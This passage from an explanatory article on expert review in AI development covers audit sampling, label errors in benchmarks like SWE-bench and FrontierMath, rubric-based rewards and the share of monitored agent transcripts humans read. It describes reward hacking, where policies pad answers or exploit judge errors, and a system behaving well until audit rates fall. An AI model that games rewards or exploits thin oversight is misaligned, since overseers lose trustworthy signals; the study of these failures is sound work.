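Now suppose one of the sampled dollars belongs to an invoice recorded at $2,000 that should have been $1,500, so 25% of the recorded amount is error. Each sampled dollar represents $100,000, so the best estimate of the total error is $25,000. But the 95% upper limit rises from $300,000 to about $343,000, which is more than the auditor can accept. The auditor then has to check more items or ask the company to correct the balance. An auditor who expects a few errors should start with a larger sample.

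This method suits AI agents that handle payments. For other work, the developer could replace dollars with another measure of what is at stake, such as the number of people who will use a piece of code. However, the upper limit assumes that an error can't exceed the recorded amount. That holds for an overstated invoice, but an agent doing a $1,000 job could delete a database worth millions. The developer would then have to sample by possible damage instead of the job's price.

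The method is also bad at finding omissions. A sale that the company never recorded has no dollars in the books, so the auditor can't select it. To find such sales, auditors can start from another list, such as delivery records, and check that each delivery has an invoice. A developer can likewise start from the files an agent changed or the messages it sent, and check that the agent's report mentions them.

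### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Factories use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a batch of products. An inspector checks a fixed number of random items and rejects the batch if too many are defective. Under a plan that checks 50 items and allows one defect, a batch with defect rate p passes with probability

(1 − p)^50 + 50 × p × (1 − p)^49.

The first term is the chance of finding no defects, and the second is the chance of finding exactly one. A graph of this probability against the defect rate is called an operating characteristic curve. The table compares this plan with one that checks 200 items and allows four defects.

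| Defect rate | Chance of passing: 50 items, one defect allowed | Chance of passing: 200 items, four defects allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 97% | over 99% |
| 1% | 91% | 95% |
| 2% | 74% | 63% |
| 5% | 28% | 3% |
| 10% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Both plans allow defects in 2% of the sample, but the larger one is better at distinguishing good batches from bad ones.

Acceptance sampling works only if the batches differ in quality. Suppose the developer in the running example divides the 100,000 outputs into 20 batches of 5,000 and uses the smaller plan, which takes all 1,000 expert labels. If every batch is 2% defective, about 15 will pass and five will fail, purely by chance. The batches that pass will be just as defective as those that fail, so rejecting batches will not lower the defect rate of the outputs the developer keeps.

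Now suppose 16 batches have no defects and the other four are 10% defective. The overall rate is still 2%, but the plan will accept all the good batches and reject each bad one 97% of the time. With the same 1,000 labels, the developer can expect to remove about 97% of the defects, compared with about 1% using ordinary spot checks.

Because one policy writes all the outputs, random batches will have nearly the same defect rate. The developer should group outputs by something likely to affect quality, such as task type, the tools the agent used or model version. Throwing away a bad batch is cheaper in AI training than in a factory, since the model can often write new outputs for a few cents each.

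### Tightening and relaxing inspection

A manufacturer that receives many batches from one supplier can also use past results to decide how strictly to inspect new ones. ISO 2859-1, an international standard for acceptance sampling, sets rules for this. Inspectors start with a normal plan and switch to a stricter one if two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail. They return to the normal plan after five batches in a row pass. After a long run of good results, they can check fewer items, provided production is steady, but they return to the normal plan if a single batch fails. If five batches fail under the stricter plan, inspectors stop accepting the product until the supplier fixes the problem.

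With the 50-item plan, the chance that at least two of the first five batches fail is 0.6% if the defect rate is 0.5%, 40% if it is 2%, and 98% if it is 5%. Under a stricter plan that also checks 50 items but allows no defects, a batch with 2% defects would pass 36% of the time instead of 74%.

These rules would let a developer move expert time away from tasks that a model does reliably. But each update during training changes the policy, so production isn't steady. The developer should therefore return to normal inspection after a major update or when the model gets a new kind of task.

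The rules also give suppliers a reason to improve, because they lose money when batches fail. Discarding a model's outputs does not improve the model unless the developer also trains it on the defects that the experts found.

Relaxed inspection is riskier if a system can recognise when it is being checked less, because it could behave well until the audit rate falls and badly afterwards. Random checks would still find the change eventually, but it would take about five times as long at an audit rate of 1% as at 5%.

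## Auditing datasets for errors

Experts can also check a developer's existing labels. A wrong answer in a test's answer key makes a correct model look wrong, and a wrong label in training data trains a model to repeat the mistake. Audits in 2026 found many errors in well-known tests that experts had already reviewed.

### How to run an audit

Auditors first have to decide what counts as an error. One question in Humanity's Last Exam was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft its words. The question was how often the main model should accept the drafts if the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 100%, because the hardware calculates slightly different numbers for the two models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the answer to exactly 100%. The old answer is wrong about the algorithm but arguably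 right about real computers, so careful auditors could disagree about whether it was an error.

The next step is to draw a random sample before anyone reviews the items. *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests how models handle misleading context, grouped 959 items by type and picked 150 with a fixed formula that others can rerun. Two people reviewed each item, and 149 passed both reviews.

Experts should judge each item without seeing its current label, since the label could sway them. In the audit of *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models make decisions that fit a given character, three experts answered 176 questions with the answer key hidden. All three agreed with the key on 157 questions, and two of the three agreed with it on the other 19. A fourth expert then reviewed those 19 to settle them and upheld the key every time. This was a weaker check because the fourth expert knew the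 official answers.

An audit based on a random sample should report an interval with its error rate. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers checked 400 random pairs of cases from a set of 6,913 pairs and found 11 in which the edited case did not contain the intended change. The estimated error rate is 2.75%, and a 95% interval suited to small counts runs from about 1.5% to 4.9%, or roughly 100 to 340 pairs in the whole set. Correcting only those 11 would leave about 180 similar errors among the unchecked pairs.

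If the auditors find no errors, they can still report an upper limit on the error rate. In *VeRA* (2026), all 209 computer-generated maths questions passed an expert audit, which gives an upper limit of 1.4% with 95% confidence. But many of the questions shared a program, so one bug could spoil several of them. Counting each of the 149 programs once raises the limit to 2.0%.

A low error rate applies only to what the auditors checked. The auditors in both *MisleadQA* and *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* assumed the original facts or labels were correct.

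Finally, the developer has to repair, discard or keep the faulty items. In *VeRA*, 1,733 of 2,299 candidates for a set of harder questions passed at first, and another 454 passed after repair. Repairs take more expert time, but discarding every disputed item could remove the hardest questions and make a test too easy. *MisleadQA* kept its one faulty item so that the models' recorded answers still matched the published test.

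### Using a model to find suspicious labels

A random sample measures the error rate but finds few errors to fix. Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) is an algorithm that uses a model to find labels that are probably wrong. It needs only the existing labels and the model's predicted probabilities for each example. The model must not have trained on the examples it is predicting, so developers usually train several copies, each on a different part of the data.

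The algorithm first sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability the model gives that label among examples that have it. Suppose the model gives outputs labelled sound an average 95% chance of being sound, and outputs labelled defective an average 60% chance of being defective. An output labelled sound then counts as probably defective if the model gives it at least a 60% chance of being defective, while an output labelled defective counts as probably sound only if the model gives it at least a 95% chance of being sound. Separate thresholds allow for a model that is generally more confident about one label than the other.

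Next, the algorithm estimates the number of wrong labels. Suppose 600 of the outputs labelled sound reach the threshold for sound, 30 reach the threshold for defective, and the rest reach neither. Scaling up to all 900 gives

900 × 30/630 ≈ 43 wrong labels.

If 45 of the outputs labelled defective reach the threshold for defective and 5 reach the threshold for sound, the same calculation gives 10 more, for a total of 53. The algorithm then ranks all the outputs by how far the probability of the current label falls below that of the most probable alternative label, and flags the top 53.

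Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. An expert who misses defects mainly in long documents would break that assumption. The model may also have learned the labellers' mistakes, in which case the method will not flag them. On a standard set of small images, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors that confident learning flagged did not match the ones people recognised.

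*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Five crowdworkers checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was checked. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. On average, the crowdworkers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the confirmed errors made up 3.3% of each dataset. The error rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick sketches. The checks cost $1,623 in total.

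The 3.3% is a lower bound, because nobody had checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag. Experts then reviewed one random unflagged image from each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and found problems with 16% of the labels. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, this adds about 14 percentage points to ImageNet's estimated error rate, raising it from 6% to about 20%, which means the algorithm had found less than a third of the errors.

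Much of that 20% depends on how an error is defined. For 9.1% of the unflagged images, the label was right, but a second label was too because the photograph showed two things. Only 6.9% had a wrong label.

### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

The error rate of Humanity's Last Exam is disputed. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say in *Humanity's Last Exam* that every question has a known solution that is unambiguous and easy to verify. FutureHouse, a research lab, used human review and AI analysis to estimate that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions have answers that are incorrect or misleading according to published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports this estimate and adds that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

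Zhai and colleagues, a team at Alibaba, audited all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several AI models attempted the question eight times to reveal conflicts with the official answer. The team's own experts made the final decisions, passing 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and classing 689 as uncertain.

Some repairs changed only the explanation, and many uncertain questions are in subjects where the team couldn't establish the right answer, so these figures don't mean that 73% of the exam is wrong. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass unchanged, the experts judged 38% of the answers wrong. If the answers they passed are right, the rate for all biology and medicine questions must be below 38%. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 33% for chemistry. These limits are consistent with FutureHouse's 29%,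 but also with a much lower rate.

On exam questions where the team had corrected the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and the typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 percentage points to 28. Some of the overconfidence models show on this exam therefore comes from errors in the answer key. But models helped identify the faulty questions and suggested some of the repairs, which may have biased the new answers towards the ones models tend to give.

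FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had more errors than its owners first realised, even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In January 2026, the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reported issues with only two problems in the hardest tier. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole set. Epoch planned a thorough human review before changing anything.

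The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. This figure is a count of the problems Epoch changed rather than an estimate from a sample, and any errors the review missed would add to it. In the hardest tier, 19 of 50 problems needed correction or removal. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by a digital agency, reports that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

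### When auditors check only suspicious items

SWE-bench gives a model a description of a software bug and runs tests on its fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a second audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

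An audit of 138 problems found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed problems had tests that could reject correct work. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name that was not in the problem description.

It would be wrong to conclude that 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and a test that rejects correct work is one reason for failing. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, so the audit shows that at least 82 of 500, or 16.4%, are flawed. In general, if auditors confirm k errors among m items chosen from a set of N, the error rate for the whole set is between

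k/N and (k + N − m)/N,

as long as the auditors are right. For SWE-bench Verified, the limits are 16.4% and 88.8%. The upper limit assumes that all 362 unaudited problems are flawed, which is very unlikely. But some of them could have tests that are too lenient, and an audit of problems that models fail would tend to miss those.

A random sample of the other problems would narrow the range. If engineers checked 100 of the 362 and found five flaws, they would estimate 18 flaws in the whole group and an error rate of 20% across all 500.

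OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

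| Dataset | Items checked | Errors confirmed | Share of checked items | Share of all items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (crowdworkers) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (engineers) | 138 | 82 | 59% | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro (engineers) | 286 | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

The last column is a lower bound only if the reviewers were right, and the SWE-bench Pro engineers may have been too ready to call a task broken. The filter had flagged every task they saw, and although they formed their own view first, they could then read the filter's analysis. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they called those broken too.

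*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who audited the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The figure differs from OpenAI's partly because the audit counted ambiguous tasks and overly strict tests, whereas OpenAI also counted tests that let incomplete work pass.

### Cleaning training data

Errors in training data can be harder to notice than errors in tests, because a model can learn them. On ImageNet, correcting the test labels barely changed the ranking of 34 models. But Northcutt and colleagues also ranked the models on only the images whose labels people had corrected. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. The corrected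 labels were all suggestions from one model, ResNet-50, so the new ranking may favour models with similar predictions.

The obvious remedy is to remove examples with suspicious labels before training. In the 2019 paper, Northcutt and colleagues did this, then gave more weight to the remaining examples in the categories that had lost the most. For instance, if 10% of all examples belong in the category "defective" but only 8% both belong there and are labelled "defective", each example in that 8% counts 1.25 times. On a standard image dataset, this worked better than seven other methods of learning from noisy labels. Removing examples with suspicious labels from ImageNet also made the trained models moderately more accurate.

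Automatically removing flagged examples is risky when the labels come from experts. Only about half of the labels flagged in the 2021 study were wrong, so deleting every flagged example would have removed the correct half too. The algorithm flags labels that a model confidently disagrees with, and when the expert is right, those labels are the most useful for training. When a label costs $200, it makes sense to have a second expert check it before discarding it.

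Preference data needs a different test, because two good judges can prefer different answers. Suppose experts re-judge a sample of comparisons without seeing the original choices, and their judgments match those choices 60% of the time. Reporting a 40% error rate would be misleading. If the experts agree with each other only 71% of the time, as on GDPval, labels as good as theirs would still fail to match 29% of the time. If errors are independent, 71% agreement between experts means each expert is right about 82% of the time, and 60% agreement with the original labels then means those labels are right about 65% of the time.

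A few hundred comparisons, each judged by two experts, would be enough to detect a gap of this size. With such a check, Banerjee and colleagues might have noticed the problem with the preferences inferred from Reddit scores, which made their models less helpful.

### When an audit needs several experts per item

One label per item is usually best for comparing two models, but an audit has to measure a precise error rate or decide what to do with individual items, so it may need several. The rule for combining those labels can then change the result. Suppose three experts review each item, and each independently objects to 10% of sound items. If one objection is enough to count an item as faulty, the audit will reject 27% of sound items, compared with 2.8% if two are required. Auditors should therefore choose the rule in advance and publish it with the result.

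For a simple factual check, one expert may be enough. Several are necessary if the question is open to interpretation, or if real errors are so rare that one reviewer's false alarms would outnumber them. In the ImageNet review, at least two experts judged each image, and they initially agreed on only 77%. They settled the rest by discussion. This took more time but showed which categories were hard to tell apart.

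Adding reviewers helps less if they all lack the same information. Three engineers had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 82 of the problems were flawed. By 2026, OpenAI also had 64 attempts at each problem by a capable model, and the new reviewers used the failures to decide where to look.

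## Written rubrics in place of item-by-item labels

Correcting old labels still leaves new outputs to be judged. Experts can describe what makes an output good once, in a rubric, and a model judge can then apply it to as many outputs as the developer likes.

### When a rubric pays for itself

A rubric saves expert time once it has graded more than

W / s

outputs, where W is the time spent writing it and s is the labelling time it saves per output. If a label takes time t and experts still check a fraction a of the outputs, s is (1 − a) × t.

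Suppose experts spend 400 hours writing and testing a general set of rules, then review 1% of outputs at 109 minutes each. The rules save an average of about 108 minutes per output, so they make up for the initial 400 hours after about 220 outputs. For the 100,000 outputs in the running example, experts would spend about 2,200 hours, mostly on reviews, compared with about 182,000 hours to label everything. If a review took only one minute, making up for the 400 hours would take about 24,000 outputs.

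A rubric written for a single prompt saves expert time only if it is used to score enough answers to that prompt. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, clinicians spent 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric. If judging a clinical note directly takes three minutes, a rubric makes up for that time after six notes, and the study scored 70 notes per case. But it used two rubrics per case and left almost half of the accepted ones unused. The clinicians spent 919 hours in total, just under a minute for each of the 57,610 notes, so the project saved time only if judging a note directly would have taken longer than that.

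The formula also counts each of the judge's verdicts as one expert label. If the judge is wrong at random 20% of the time, each verdict is worth about 0.36 clean labels, and the break-even point for a three-minute note rises from six notes to about 16.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model at Anthropic to be harmless using written principles instead of asking people which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 short principles for each of two training stages. One is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

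In the first stage, a model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful advice, such as how to hack into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer according to a randomly drawn principle, rewrites the answer, and repeats these two steps several times. The developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model estimates the probability that each answer is better under a randomly drawn principle. These probabilities and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness train a reward model for ordinary reinforcement learning. The principles have no weights, but drawing them at random averages over them. This made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout.

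The second stage produced 182,831 comparisons, which would have taken people about 3,000 hours at a minute each. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harmlessness labels. The test probably favoured the new method, because the workers who supplied the older labels had rewarded evasive answers, while those in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. This change in what counted as a good answer is also an argument for written principles, since a developer whose aims change can rewrite a few sentences instead of collecting new labels.

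### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves much to the judge's discretion. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more precise method developed at OpenAI. Researchers break a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it apologises briefly, refuses the request or criticises the user. They write rules that rank combinations of these statements. If the model should refuse a request, a refusal with a brief apology is ideal, a judgmental refusal is worse, and complying is unacceptable.

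A language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true of an answer. The total reward is

r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where r is the score from an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness. The researchers fit the weights w to about 6,700 sets of four artificial answers, aiming for each better answer to beat each worse one by at least one point. For example, if the reward model gives a polite refusal 2.0 and a judgmental one 2.5, a weight of −1.5 on "judgmental" creates the required gap. Reinforcement learning then uses the total as its reward.

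The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the judge's instructions. The table shows how human evaluators rated the trained models. The F1 score combines the other two columns.

| Training data | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
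| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules work better than human labels if a needless refusal is about as bad as an unsafe answer. But on unsafe requests from real users, an automatic check found unsafe content in 4.0% of answers from the model trained with rules, compared with 0.2% for the model trained with human labels. A developer mainly worried about unsafe answers might therefore prefer human labels.

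The first model trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the test, because too few of the comparisons ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. The researchers had to add such examples by hand. A rule can penalise needless refusals directly if the judge model can detect them. The largest judge classified 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 44%.

### Rubrics as rewards

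Many expert tasks need criteria specific to each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 units, but a safe dose for the first four hours is about 150.

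A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for criteria about avoiding common mistakes, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. A second version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, worked slightly better overall. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

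Gunjal and colleagues compared different rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts from HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The table shows the model's scores on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Reward | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
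| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Experts may therefore only need to supply a good answer and leave the rubric to a model. This saves time if answers are short, but on GDPval's seven-hour tasks, writing the criteria would probably be faster than writing the answer. Experts may not need to spend long on weights either, since removing the importance labels raised the score slightly in another test. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gains could come from learning what that judge scores highly.

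Rubrics also work alongside automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone.

### HealthBench and other expert rubrics

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, written by 262 physicians from 60 countries.

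Physicians also checked the model judge's verdicts on a set of 34 common criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians. In a smaller check of 52 cases in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), other model judges scored lower against the physicians (0.667 to 0.674) than the physicians scored against each other (0.728).

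Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. Very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Completing the case description before experts write or apply criteria may therefore reduce disagreement, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

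Other projects give a better idea of the time and money required. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked in turn on the reference answer and rubric for each of 872 tasks. Each expert earned $44 to $74 per task, and the total was about $154,000, or $177 per task. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) took about 1,200 hours for 20 financial scenarios, each with six tasks that share a rubric. That is 60 hours per scenario, or the time needed for 33 reviews of 109 minutes each. Those hours include preparing the cases and reference answers, so a rubric alone would make up for its writing time after replacing fewer than 33 reviews.

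### Letting a model write the first draft

Models can write rubrics for cents, but the drafts don't always match what experts want. In the clinical study, clinicians' rubrics at first agreed more with each other than with a model's rubrics on how to rank notes. For the last three versions of the software, the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' at least as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other, partly because the notes had improved so much that they were hard to rank. Canvas Medical, which makes the software, funded the study.

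*RubricRAG* (2026) found that showing a model human-written rubrics for similar questions made the model's rubrics more like human ones, and worked better than fine-tuning. An expert's rubric for one prompt can therefore improve the model's drafts for similar prompts and save time on them, which lowers the break-even point.

*Rubricon* (2026) uses models to select rubric drafts, fill gaps and remove misleading criteria. It recommends that experts always review and improve the result, which it says should be much faster than starting from nothing. But the improvements it reports in evaluation and training come from the automatic steps, so they don't show how much expert editing would add.

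### What experts leave out

Experts can often recognise good work without being able to list everything that makes it good. The clinical study tested for this by having each clinician pick the best and worst of several notes before writing a rubric. It accepted a rubric only if, across three scoring runs, the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Some failures may have come from early drafts, mistakes by the judge or notes of nearly equal quality. Clinicians said treatment plans and patients' emotions were among the hardest things to turn into criteria.

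This test can catch a bad rubric with little effort, but ranking the best note above the worst is fairly easy. A second expert who reviews the criteria can find other problems. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of finance and law tasks, experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria written by others. However, a reviewer who sees only a list of sensible criteria may not notice what is missing.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that explicit rules are harder to write for subjective work such as essays. They suggest using rules to check clear requirements, such as avoiding slang, and a reward model trained on human preferences to judge qualities such as coherence. The developer would still have to buy some labels.

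### When training exploits the wording

Gaps in a rubric matter more in training because the policy can learn to exploit them, much as it can over-optimise a learned reward. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained for too long added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious version of this in medicine and science, even with a strong judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should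 contain, so adding statements was an effective way to raise the score. The judges without the rubric were also models, so experts might have seen the trade-off differently.

Weighted sums make this easier, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, because meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), one important criterion and one optional one. An answer that meets only the two essential criteria scores 2.0/3.0, or 67%, and so does an answer that meets everything except the safe dose. If the essential criteria counted only when an answer met both, the second answer would score 33%.

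*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. Neither method can reward a quality that the rubric leaves out.

Revising a rubric during training can add criteria it lacks. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) has models propose changes to a question's rubric and test them by comparing answers. It also describes EvoRubric, which trains a single model both to answer questions and to write the rubrics. If experts make the changes instead, each new version has to save as much expert time as it took to write before the policy changes enough to need another. A 17.7-minute revision that replaces three-minute labels would do this within one group of 16 answers, but experts would have to work throughout training.

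### Errors the judge keeps repeating

Training also rewards the judge's misreadings of a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the model had just started to get credit for. They counted the credit as wrong if three frontier models all rejected it.

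| Judge used in training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its improvement after step 200, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving. The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed things the answer hadn't stated, or accepted a related but different claim. Experts can prevent some mistakes of the first kind by writing criteria that each test one thing, as PRBench requires.

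In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases to study how a policy finds such weaknesses. In practice, the developer doesn't know the biases and needs experts to check a sample of the verdicts.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has a good design for testing a model judge against physicians. Three senior physicians judged 159 randomly chosen answers, criterion by criterion, without seeing the model's verdicts or each other's. The study compared each physician with the other two, asking a fourth to settle disagreements. The model judge passed if it did at least as well as the lower quartile of the physicians, or if its 95% interval included their average. The second condition is too generous, because a smaller sample widens the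 interval and makes the test easier to pass.

Developers also need to repeat the check during training. A check before training might have missed the problem, because GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the frontier models on 83% of medical criteria for the untrained model's answers. The problem was much clearer in the new credits. If experts checked samples of 100 new credits, the standard error would be about five percentage points, small enough to detect a rise from 39% to 65%. Developers could also use these labels to correct the judge's average score statistically, but the policy would still receive the wrong rewards.

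Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that could help decide when to call in experts. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable it found those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of when the frontier models' score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it gave no useful warning in runs where the weak judge did the scoring.

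## How much expert time oversight of frontier models would take

A rubric lets a model judge do most of the grading, but experts still have to check the judge. The time needed for any kind of expert review is

hours = outputs × audit rate × minutes per review / 60.

The right audit rate depends on whether the labels are for estimating error rates, stopping bad outputs or training a model.

### Labels for estimating, stopping and training

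To estimate a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, a developer needs

1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,000

random labels. At an assumed ten minutes each, they would take one person about three months. Because the number barely depends on volume, it means an audit rate of 3% for 100,000 outputs but only 0.003% for 100 million.

With the model judge from the running example, sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately would reduce the 3,000 labels to about 1,200. But a developer usually wants more than one estimate. Separate estimates for 20 kinds of task would take 20 times as many labels, and repeating them monthly would take that many again each month.

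Stopping bad outputs is different because the work grows with the number of outputs. The judge in the running example flags 6.5% of outputs, so experts would have to review 6,500 of 100,000 outputs, or 6.5 million of 100 million.

The expert time needed for training depends mainly on how much the model learns from each label. In an experiment by Asghari and colleagues, an efficient method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard training with 200,000. At ten minutes per comparison, the efficient method would take about 1.7 working years and standard training about 17. At 109 minutes, the time a GDPval review takes, they would take about 18 and 182 years. The experiment used a simulated rater, so these figures only illustrate how much learning efficiency matters.

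| Use | Labels | Hours at ten minutes each | With ten times as many outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimating a 2% error rate | 3,000 | 500 | No change |
| Reviewing every flag among 100,000 outputs | 6,500 | 1,083 | Ten times the hours |
| Training, efficient method | 20,000 | 3,333 | More only if there is more to learn |
| Training, standard method | 200,000 | 33,333 | More only if there is more to learn |

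### What the laboratories review now

Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research collected what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about reviewing their internal agents. Both companies use models called monitors to read the agents' work and flag anything suspicious. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, each a record of an agent's activity. Automated steps filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50 transcripts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, gives the same number and adds that the readers are researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted.

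The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, from which Pistillo and colleagues infer a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore read between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of them, at most a hundredth of the 0.01% that Pistillo and colleagues give as a general upper limit. They also calculate from OpenAI's disclosures that the company's system escalates 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding agents' trajectories for review.

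These rates are less certain than they look because the Anthropic calculation combines a risk report from August 2026 with a later post about measuring AI development, and the two may not count exactly the same activity. The calculation also covers only the company's most-used internal platform. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, an Israeli news report, says about 30,000 agents work on that platform at any moment. That makes about five million agent-hours a week, so if all the figures cover the same work, the average transcript records three to six minutes of activity. An agent can do a lot in that time, but a ten-minute review seems plausible for a typical transcript.

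If OpenAI had 50 million trajectories a week, its escalation rates would give people between 500 and 5,000 cases to read. A random sample of 3,000 would be large enough to measure a 2% error rate well, but the escalated cases can't serve as one because they are those that looked most suspicious.

### What more review would take

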